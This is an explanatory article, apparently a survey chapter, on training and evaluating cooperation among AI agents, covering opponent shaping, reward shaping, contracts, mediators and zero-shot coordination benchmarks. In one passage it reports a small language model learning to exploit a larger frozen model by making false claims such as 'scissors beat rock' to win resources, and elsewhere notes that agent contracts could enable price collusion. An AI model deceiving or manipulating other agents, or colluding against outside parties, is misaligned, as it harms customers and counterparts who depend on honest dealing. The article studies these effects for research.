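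Piche and colleagues, several of whom helped invent Advantage Alignment, adapted the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They compared it with selfish training and with team training, in which each agent learned from the sum of both payoffs. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split over eight seeds.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
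|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Team | Team | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Team | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Team | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained as a team came within a fraction of a point of the best possible result, 50 each, but had no defence against a selfish agent. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned a somewhat lower joint payoff but lost little to selfish opponents. They also exploited the team-trained agents to some extent, so they were not simply following a norm of fairness.

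The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight seeds produced greedy agents. With the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The method also needs the other agent's payoffs during training, which a competing company would be unlikely to share.

Piche and colleagues trained their agents partly against earlier versions of the same agents, which gave them somewhat varied partners. When the researchers kept these partners but removed the shaping term, the agents became greedy in every run. This suggests that modest variety among partners is not enough on its own. It does not contradict the results with mixed groups, because earlier versions of one model are probably much more alike than random strategies.

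### Shaping as exploitation

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate how the other players learn. The definition doesn't require the manipulation to benefit them. A self-interested agent shapes others towards the outcome that gives it the highest reward, which is mutual cooperation only if the others can resist outcomes that are worse for them.

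Lee and colleagues recently had a network discover a rule that updates an agent's policy using only the agent's own observations and payoffs. They trained the rule against copies of itself, naive learners, fixed strategies and opponents trained to exploit it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents using the rule cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds.

When the agent played a naive learner, both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the agent in 16.4 per cent. To check that the agent's changing policy had caused this, the researchers replayed the games with the agent using its final policy from the first match onwards. The naive learner then cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds.

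The ability to exploit naive learners can also backfire. M-FOS and a related method had trained only against naive learners, which yield in the game of chicken. When Lee and colleagues held a tournament of shaping methods in that game, both methods always drove straight. The discovered rule did not give way, so their games against it mostly ended in crashes.

Lu and colleagues suggested that M-FOS could one day shape trading models, recommendation systems and "any system trained on real-world data". Freezing a system's weights would stop others from shaping it through its training, but they could still exploit it. Weis and colleagues froze an agent's weights and found that it could still be extorted because it adapted during the game.

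A frozen language model can be exploited too. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with fixed weights and its reasoning set to low. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model was winning more than its share in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because that opponent punished greedy proposals.

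## Is it better to change what agents want or the rules they play under?

A designer can get both players in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate in two ways. The first is to train each agent on a reward that also depends on how well the other does. The second is to leave the agents selfish and change the game, for example by adding payments, contracts or a record of past behaviour, so that each does better by cooperating.

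Which works better depends largely on who controls the agents. A company that owns all of them can give them new rewards. Separate owners have less reason to do so, because an agent that is also rewarded when others do well may earn less for its owner.

### Guilt and envy

The simplest way to change what agents want is to give them a shared reward. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes several problems with this approach: credit assignment gets harder as the group grows, agents may not know the group's total reward (for privacy reasons, for instance), and agents trained this way can depend too heavily on their particular partners.

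They turned instead to a model from economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. With N agents that earn r₁, …, r_N, agent i learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents. The first penalty, with weight α, applies when others earn more and works like envy. The second, with weight β, applies when the agent itself earns more and works like guilt.

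In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone defector now gets 3 − 3β and a lone cooperator gets −3α. Once β exceeds 1/3, guilt makes cooperating the better response to a cooperator. Defecting is still the better response to a defector, and envy widens the gap, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The game then resembles a stag hunt, in which agents have no incentive to exploit a cooperator (greed) but may still defect to avoid being exploited (fear).

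Rewards in a video game arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared agents' running totals, in which older rewards gradually fade. A single apple then affects the penalty for many steps. If the totals kept 96 per cent of their value at each step, an agent that stayed one apple ahead of everyone else would receive a guilt penalty equivalent to 25 steps at full strength. With β = 0.05, the value that worked best, the agent would lose up to 1.25 points for an apple worth 1.

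The researchers tested groups of five in Cleanup and Harvest, the river-cleaning and apple-picking games described earlier. With guilt, two of the five agents in Cleanup consistently cleaned, and the group collected many more apples than selfish agents did. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a great deal, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others for overpicking, and each fine reduced its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50.

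In Cleanup, a guilty agent can quickly narrow the gap by cleaning, because this gives the others more apples. Harvest instead requires restraint, and a fine discourages greed as it happens. The penalties helped partly because they came early, long before selfish behaviour reduced the agents' rewards. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

Both solutions had drawbacks. The fines in Harvest used up much of what the group gained. Guilt worked in Cleanup only if most of the group felt it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

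### Mixing selfish and generous agents

If one kind of preference is exploitable, a population with varied preferences might do better. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, described each agent's preference as an angle. When an agent earns r and the others earn r̄ on average, the current angle is

θ = arctan(r̄ / r)

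The angle is 0° if only the agent earns anything, 45° if it earns the same as the others' average, and 90° if only the others earn anything. The agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between this angle and its target. Even "selfish" agents, whose target is 0°, therefore lose a little when others earn more, which gives them a slight incentive to keep others' earnings down.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The table shows average group returns in Cleanup and a version of Harvest.

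| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° (prosocial) | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The mixed population with an average of 75° did best in Cleanup, but this is weak evidence that variety helps, because there was no uniform population at 75° to compare it with. At 45°, where there were both mixed and uniform populations, mixing made little difference. The agents' average generosity seems to have mattered more than how much they differed.

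Rewards were also unequal in the uniformly altruistic populations. A small proportion of the agents received most of them, although every agent preferred the others to have them.

### Shared rewards and fair ones

A shared reward can produce the same inequality, because it depends only on the group's total. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, compared agents trained on their own rewards with agents trained on the group's average. In a four-agent version of Cleanup, the agents trained on their own rewards failed to learn the task. Those trained on the average succeeded, but one agent took most of the apples while another mostly cleaned.

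Their alternative, FCGrad, calculates two gradients for each agent, one for its own expected reward and one for the group's average. If the two are compatible, the agent follows a weighted mixture. If they conflict, it starts from the gradient of whichever objective is currently lower and removes the part that would harm the other. When the agent is doing worse than average, for example, it follows

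g = g_own − (g_own · g_group / |g_group|²) · g_group

Suppose an agent's policy has two parameters, the gradient of its own reward is (2, 1), and the gradient of the group's reward is (−1, 1). The adjusted gradient is (1.5, 1.5). A small step along it raises the agent's own reward and leaves the group's unchanged.

The table shows reward inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same reward. In this Coin Game, 15 of 16 coins were one agent's colour, so maximising the total reward meant giving that agent nearly all of it.

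| Training | Coin Game | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Shared reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

Low inequality can also mean that everyone is equally poor, as happened with inequity aversion in Harvest. FCGrad avoided this. In Cleanup, its average reward was about the same as with a shared reward, and in Harvest it was the highest of all the methods.

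Kim and Sycara also present a proof that each agent's expected reward converges to the group's average, provided that conflicts between the gradients keep recurring. This condition is not sufficient. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player's own gradient is −1 and the gradient of the average is +1/2. These have opposite signs, so removing the conflict leaves a gradient of zero. If one player cooperates with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, their expected rewards stay at 0.3 and 2.7. The method can help only if an agent can improve one objective without harming the other.

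Changing the reward can also affect whether training works. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments with private, mixed and fully cooperative rewards, while keeping the underlying payoffs the same. For some algorithms, training broke down numerically under some rewards but not others.

### Paying and punishing other agents

Agents can also change each other's rewards. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, which lowers its reward by 1, before the other can leave through a door and receive 10. Neither will pull the lever without an incentive. If the agent that leaves gives the other 2, it ends up with 8 and the other with 1.

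An ordinary learner has trouble discovering this even if it can make payments, because a payment lowers its own reward immediately, while the other agent may need many episodes to change its behaviour. Yang and colleagues' method, LIO (learning to incentivize others), therefore uses a form of opponent shaping based on payments instead of moves. Each agent has a separate function that sets payments for the other agents' actions. The recipients update their policies using these payments, and everyone plays again. Each payer then adjusts its function according to how much its own reward rose, minus a cost for what it paid.

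Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they can calculate the gradients exactly. The agents also consistently found the best solution in Escape Room and divided the work almost optimally in Cleanup. However, *D3C* (2020) reports that this version of Cleanup was easier than the usual one, because apples grew quickly and agents always faced the same way, and that an ordinary learning algorithm also did well in it.

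Learned payments can also stop working when the size of the rewards changes. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a payment for cooperating must exceed 1 to change a selfish player's choice. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, the payment would have to exceed 10. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO agents cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma with its original payoffs, but did much worse when the researchers rescaled the payoffs. Agents with inequity aversion did not cooperate in either version.

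Their own method, DRIVE, uses differences in rewards, which scale with the payoffs. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. Suppose a lone defector reports 3 to a cooperator that has been averaging 0. The difference is −3, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 3. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, both against a cooperator (2 instead of 0) and against a defector (3 instead of 1), and multiplying all the payoffs by ten would not change that.

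Punishment can work the same way. In the five-player public goods game described earlier, a player that contributes loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines it δ for not contributing, the gradient becomes −0.4 + 4δ, so contributing raises its payoff when δ is above 0.1. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, punishing also reduced the punisher's own payoff. Fines of 0.2 produced full cooperation only if that reduction was small, while fines of 0.3 produced it at every reduction they tried.

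The agents first learn which of another agent's actions would hurt them most, then treat those actions as defection. They punish worse defections more heavily, and punish less often if earlier fines have not reduced defection. In the Coin Game, the agents earned a combined 24.6 points with this method and almost nothing without the part that detects defection. Removing the rule for how often to punish made no real difference, at least when all the agents used the same method.

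DRIVE and this form of punishment are hard to classify as changing either the game or the agents, because in both, a built-in rule decides when to exchange rewards or impose a fine. A selfish owner would often want to switch that rule off, since the punisher alone gives up reward to impose a fine, while the entire group benefits.

### Contracts and mediators

Allowing gifts does not solve a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Once the other player has cooperated, a selfish player gains nothing by paying the reward it promised, and the other player can foresee this. The promise to pay must be binding before anyone acts.

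*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) defines a contract as a rule that transfers rewards between agents depending on the state and their actions. The transfers always add up to zero. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. Agents can still choose any action, but the transfers then happen automatically.

Suppose the two prisoners sign a contract under which a lone defector pays t to the cooperator.

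| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| Defect | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. A player facing a defector gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If t is above 1, cooperating is better for both players, whatever the other does. Each expects 1 without the contract and 2 with it, so both have a reason to sign. Both then cooperate, so neither has to transfer t to the other.

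At t = 1.5, the players get equal payoffs in every cell. Two self-interested agents that sign this contract therefore become a team, just as if a designer had given them a shared reward, except that each agreed to it for its own benefit.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents have full information and a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's strategy remains a best response to the others' at any point the game might reach, which rules out empty threats.

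The theorem does not guarantee fairness, and in these equilibria the proposer takes the entire gain. In the example, the proposer could add a signing fee of 1, which would leave the other player with 1, the same as without a contract, and the proposer with 3. Letting several agents propose contracts removes the guarantee of the highest total, because an agent may then behave badly at first to get better terms later. A limit on payments would make the result fairer, but could also rule out the best contracts.

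In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts produced much higher total rewards than selfish training or gifts in nearly every game. In one traffic game, an ambulance loses 100 points for every step of delay, while the cars ahead of it lose 1. The cars gain nothing by letting it through unless it can transfer reward to them.

Standard learning methods struggled with contracts in the harder versions of Cleanup, because agents have to learn how to behave under a contract before they can judge whether to sign it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained agents under random contracts first, then let them propose and accept their own. In every complex game except two-agent Harvest, agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller that chose every agent's actions. In two-agent Harvest, the agents had so much space that there was hardly a dilemma.

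However, the researchers had to design the possible contracts themselves. In Harvest, for example, an agent paid the other agents whenever it took an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

A mediator can solve the prisoner's dilemma without payments. Each player can act for itself or delegate, letting the mediator choose its action. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating gives a payoff of 2 and refusing gives at most 1. If the other player refuses, delegating has the same result as defecting, which is the best choice in that case. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating.

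### CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these changes to the game using language models, which can read the rules of a new game without being retrained. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

The models played four social dilemmas:

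- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with the payoffs used here.
- **Public goods**, in which three players can contribute to a pool that the game multiplies by 1.5, so that a contributor gets back half of what it put in.
- **Traveller's dilemma**, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its price plus 2 and the other gets that same price minus 2. Each seller therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2.
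- **Trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners each round and saw their new partner's recent games. In a fuller version, they also saw the recent games of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, every player proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group voted on which to use.

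The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
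| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts came out ahead mostly because of their results in the public goods game. With three players, retaliating against one that did not contribute also hurts one that cooperated, whereas a contract can charge the non-contributor alone. In the trust game, repetition did better than contracts, and the models often failed to write a contract that made cooperation the best choice.

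Tewolde and colleagues then simulated selection by starting with equal shares of the six models and letting those with higher payoffs become more common. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02, as selfish models displaced GPT-4o, the only one that sometimes cooperated. With repetition it rose to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts to almost exactly 1. They could not run this test for reputation because players kept changing partners, which left no fixed pairings to compare.

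This is good evidence that competition can favour cooperation under the right rules. But the simulation only changed how common each of the six models was. None of them could learn new ways to exploit the others, whereas agents trained against a fixed opponent often learn to exploit it.

The weak results for reputation are harder to explain. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so a partner gained little by cooperating. A record of defection is also ambiguous, since the partner may have been punishing someone else. Payoffs were lower when the models saw the fuller history, even though it should have resolved this ambiguity. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly.

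In theory, the mechanisms should all work. Tewolde and colleagues proved that in any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, mediation and contracts can each support the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation can also do this if the game is likely enough to continue.

However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If everyone else rejects a contract, for example, one player's acceptance changes nothing. In Christoffersen and colleagues' stronger theorem, a single agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which rules out such bad equilibria but also lets that agent keep all the gains. Under Tewolde and colleagues' rules, the players still have to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

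The mechanisms ranked differently in a stag hunt, where the only problem was coordination. With a top payoff of 5, the models averaged 3.7 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and at least 4.9 with either form of reputation. When players already want the same outcome, a contract may only add terms that weaker models can misunderstand.

Contracts also moved points between players. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These averages varied a lot between runs, but they show that one player can do badly even when the group total is high.

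### What each approach requires

Changing agents' rewards works only if their owners agree to it, and Yang and colleagues point out that self-interested parties may not adopt a reward based on the whole group's results. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fully prosocial agent always cooperates, so it gets 0 against a selfish agent, which gets 3. Two prosocial agents get 2 each, and two selfish agents get 1 each. Owners deciding whether to make their agents prosocial therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma themselves. Piche and colleagues' team-trained language models were also vulnerable to selfish agents.

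The objection is weaker in a stag hunt, where an owner can gain by making its own agent prosocial even if the other owner leaves its agent unchanged. It does not apply when one company owns every agent. A shared reward is then the obvious choice, unless the company cares how the rewards are distributed.

Contracts avoid the problem of consent because each agent signs for its own benefit, but someone has to enforce them. In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, an agent cannot break a contract because the payments are part of its reward, and in CoopEval, the researchers' software enforced the contracts. Two companies' agents would need a court, an escrow account or a platform that both sides trust. Both sides would also have to trust a mediator, while repeated play requires only that the players expect to meet again.

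The contract must also depend on something both sides can observe. If defections are detected only half the time, the payment in the example has to exceed 2 instead of 1. The tyre maker can fine its subcontractor for delivering late, because both can see the date. A contract about whether the subcontractor tried its best would be much harder to write.

Finally, the agents need a form of payment worth about as much to the receiver as to the giver. Money often works, but Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which is worth less to anyone else. Kim and Sycara raise a related objection to gifts in Cleanup. An agent that cleans all day in return for transferred reward still collects no apples, so its owner gains nothing if the owner wanted apples.

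None of these conditions protects people outside the agreement. Two competing shops could use the same kind of contract to collude, by making whichever one cuts its prices pay the other, and customers would overpay for longer if the contract were better enforced.

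## What happens when agents meet partners they did not train with?

Suppose the tyre maker replaces its lorry scheduler with one from another of its factories. A blank report had come to mean that nothing had changed at the first factory, but that no batch was ready at the second. The new pair shares the company's goal, but the scheduler misreads blank reports and keeps the lorries in the yard while finished tyres pile up.

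Agents that train as a team often depend on private conventions like these. Self-interested agents can also fail with a stranger by cooperating with a partner that exploits them, or by defecting against one that would have cooperated. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, can expose these weaknesses.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. They get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Two agents that train together soon settle on a lever, perhaps the fourth, and score 1 every time. Another pair may settle on the seventh and do just as well. But if an agent from the first pair plays with an agent from the second, they score 0.

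To measure this, researchers train S pairs separately and let J(i, j) be the score when the first agent from run i plays with the second agent from run j. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual averages:

self-play = (1/S) · Σᵢ J(i, i)

cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} J(i, j)

In the lever game, the average score is 1 in self-play but about 0.1 in cross-play, because two training runs settle on the same lever only one time in ten.

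Now suppose one of the levers gives 0.9 points instead of 1. Agents that train together ignore it, since the other nine give more. But it is the best choice for two strangers, because both can recognise the odd lever and get 0.9. If they each aimed for a 1-point lever, they would match one time in nine and average 0.11.

In the problem that Hu and colleagues call zero-shot coordination, agents that did not train together must cooperate the first time they meet. Their designers may agree beforehand on a general learning method, but not on how to play a particular game. Ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and three co-authors described in 2010, is a broader problem in which an agent's teammates could have learned by any method. A robot that joins an existing football team, for example, usually has to work out how its teammates behave while it plays with them.

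### Shuffling the labels

Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method, uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry φ is a way of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises

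average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

During training, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled copy of the game. If both agents aim for the fourth lever, the relabelling sends the second agent to each of the nine 1-point levers equally often, so they average 0.11 points. If both aim for the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 because the relabelling doesn't move that lever.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team tries to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. The game ends after three mistakes.

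Agents can develop many different private conventions for what a hint means. Agents trained with SAD (simplified action decoder), the best learning method of the time, averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to get its partner to discard its first card, but the partner played its second card.

Other-Play, which shuffled the five colours during training, raised the agents' cross-play score to 15.32 and barely changed their self-play score. Training the agents to also predict which of their cards they could safely play raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

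Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points from games that ended early.

### Taking hints literally

Shuffling the colours rules out a convention such as "blue means play your first card", but it still allows conventions that treat every colour the same. One of the Other-Play agents used "any colour means play your fifth card". The designer also has to know the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to symmetries that an algorithm learns, including some that go beyond relabelling.

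*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach and illustrates it with another small game. A sender sees either a cat or a dog, and a receiver must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The sender can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that the receiver sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. The receiver can decline to guess and earn 0.5 points.

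Agents that train together learn to signal with the light. "On" means cat in half of the training runs and dog in the other half, so when agents from different runs are paired, they score 10 if their meanings match and −10 if they don't, which averages about 0.

An off-belief learner interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, but expects everyone to follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. If h is everything an agent has seen and done, its expected score is

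V(h) = Σₛ Pr(s | h, π₀) · V_π₁(s)

where s runs over the situations the agent might be in. Let π₀ be a policy that acts at random. The light then tells the receiver nothing, so a guess is worth 0 on average and the receiver declines, for 0.5. Removing the barrier gives −5 + 10 = 5, because the receiver will make good use of what it sees. The sender therefore removes the barrier, and so would a sender from any other training run.

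Treating the past and the future differently is essential here. If the sender expected the receiver to act at random in the future too, removing the barrier would be worth −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8, so the sender would instead end the game for 1 point.

The first round of off-belief learning produces an agent that relies only on the literal content of a hint. The designer can then repeat the process with this agent's policy as the new π₀. At the second level, an agent assumes that its partner shares useful facts and avoids bad moves, so it can infer a little more from each hint. The table gives Hu and colleagues' results for two-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores when the partner is a network that imitates human players.

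| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a team can score almost 21 points without any conventions. Hu and colleagues also proved that off-belief learning leads to a single policy for a given π₀, so separate runs should produce compatible agents. The proof applies only when players take turns. In a one-step game where both act at once, like the lever game, the method is identical to self-play.

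### Playing with people

People find unfamiliar partners difficult too. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two AI agents with human experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Both agents scored higher overall than the experts when paired with unfamiliar people, but the experts had a clear lead when their partner was another expert.

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces stand-ins for human players. The researchers trained networks to imitate the moves in more than 100,000 two-player games, then improved them with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from human play. The stand-ins averaged 22.76 points when playing with copies of themselves.

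An off-belief learning agent scored 21.04 with these partners, even though it trained without human data. An Other-Play agent scored 13.91. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose each move directly, scored 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions described the conventions that the human players used.

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play trains a population of agents by self-play, saves copies at several stages of training, and trains a new agent to do well with all the copies. Dizdarević and colleagues used 144 copies, but the resulting agent scored only 14.01 with the human stand-ins. The designer has to guess which partners the agent will meet, and a population of self-play agents may not include any that play like a person.

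Training with varied partners has been more useful in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together in a shared kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes an agent that trained with a range of suboptimal partners and then played with people. It collided with people less often than the comparison agents did, and they found it easier to work with.

### Programs that can work with strangers

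Language models can choose different conventions even when they were trained on much of the same text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took a light to mean a dog, and each treated its own choice as the natural one.

The researchers also had models write programs to play the game. Some programs paired "cat" with "on" because they listed both first. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order is no more reliable, since cat comes before dog in English but after it in German (*Katze* and *Hund*).

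When the models that chose each move directly were given a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently removed the barrier, which guaranteed 5 points. But the same instruction hurt performance in games where agents could have developed a convention as they played, because they kept choosing the safe option.

A few of the same researchers soon got much better results with newer models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a program, test it against itself and revise it. The instructions asked for a program that would work well with independently written partners. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

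The researchers used Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which some kitchens require players to agree on a convention during play. The table shows their results averaged over six kitchens.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

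Programs written by different models also worked well together. Memory is unlikely to explain the results, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the programs also did well in two new ones. The models may still have benefited from reading about the game.

When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximise self-play scores instead, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. More capable models are therefore better at both building private conventions and avoiding them, depending on the goal they are given. Newer models do not always handle the simple games better. In the cat-and-dog game, Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

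In Hanabi, which agent does best depends on its partner. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with the human stand-ins from Dizdarević and colleagues and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions popular among human players.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human stand-ins | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a bonus for random actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
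| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable's program, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The first agent is almost perfect with separately trained copies of itself, but loses more than half its score with the human stand-ins. Fable's program scores about 5 points less than the first agent when each plays with its own kind, but far more with both outside partners. The last agent is a neural network that learns by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves that Fable's program would make. It scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the 21.05 the bot scores with itself.

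A high cross-play score between training runs is thus a poor guide to how well an agent will play with people. It may be a better guide to whether two companies using the same method would end up with compatible agents. Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details, and kept the 11 that learned to play the card game Yokai competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The experiment covered only one method and one game.

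### Mixed teams in an open world

Teams can also fail to coordinate even when every member is competent and they can talk to each other. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ALEM, a benchmark set in a survival game where three agents explore, make tools, trade and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment, and others require one agent to finish what another has started. The benchmark scores these tasks separately from the rest of the game, as a percentage of the maximum.

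At the hardest setting, three copies of GPT-5.4 scored 11.8 per cent on ordinary tasks but only 4.2 per cent on coordination. Three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8 per cent on ordinary tasks and 17.5 per cent on coordination, matching the coordination score of agents that had trained in the game for a billion steps.

Tessera and colleagues then built six teams from different models and compared each team's score with the average its members scored when playing with copies of themselves. All six mixed teams did worse on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while scores on ordinary tasks were 1.1 points higher. Part of the loss may come from how roles were assigned. When the members of one team swapped roles, its coordination score rose from 5.0 to 8.6 per cent, still below the 11.9 per cent expected from its members. Six teams are too few to show which combinations work.

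### Cooperative agents among selfish ones

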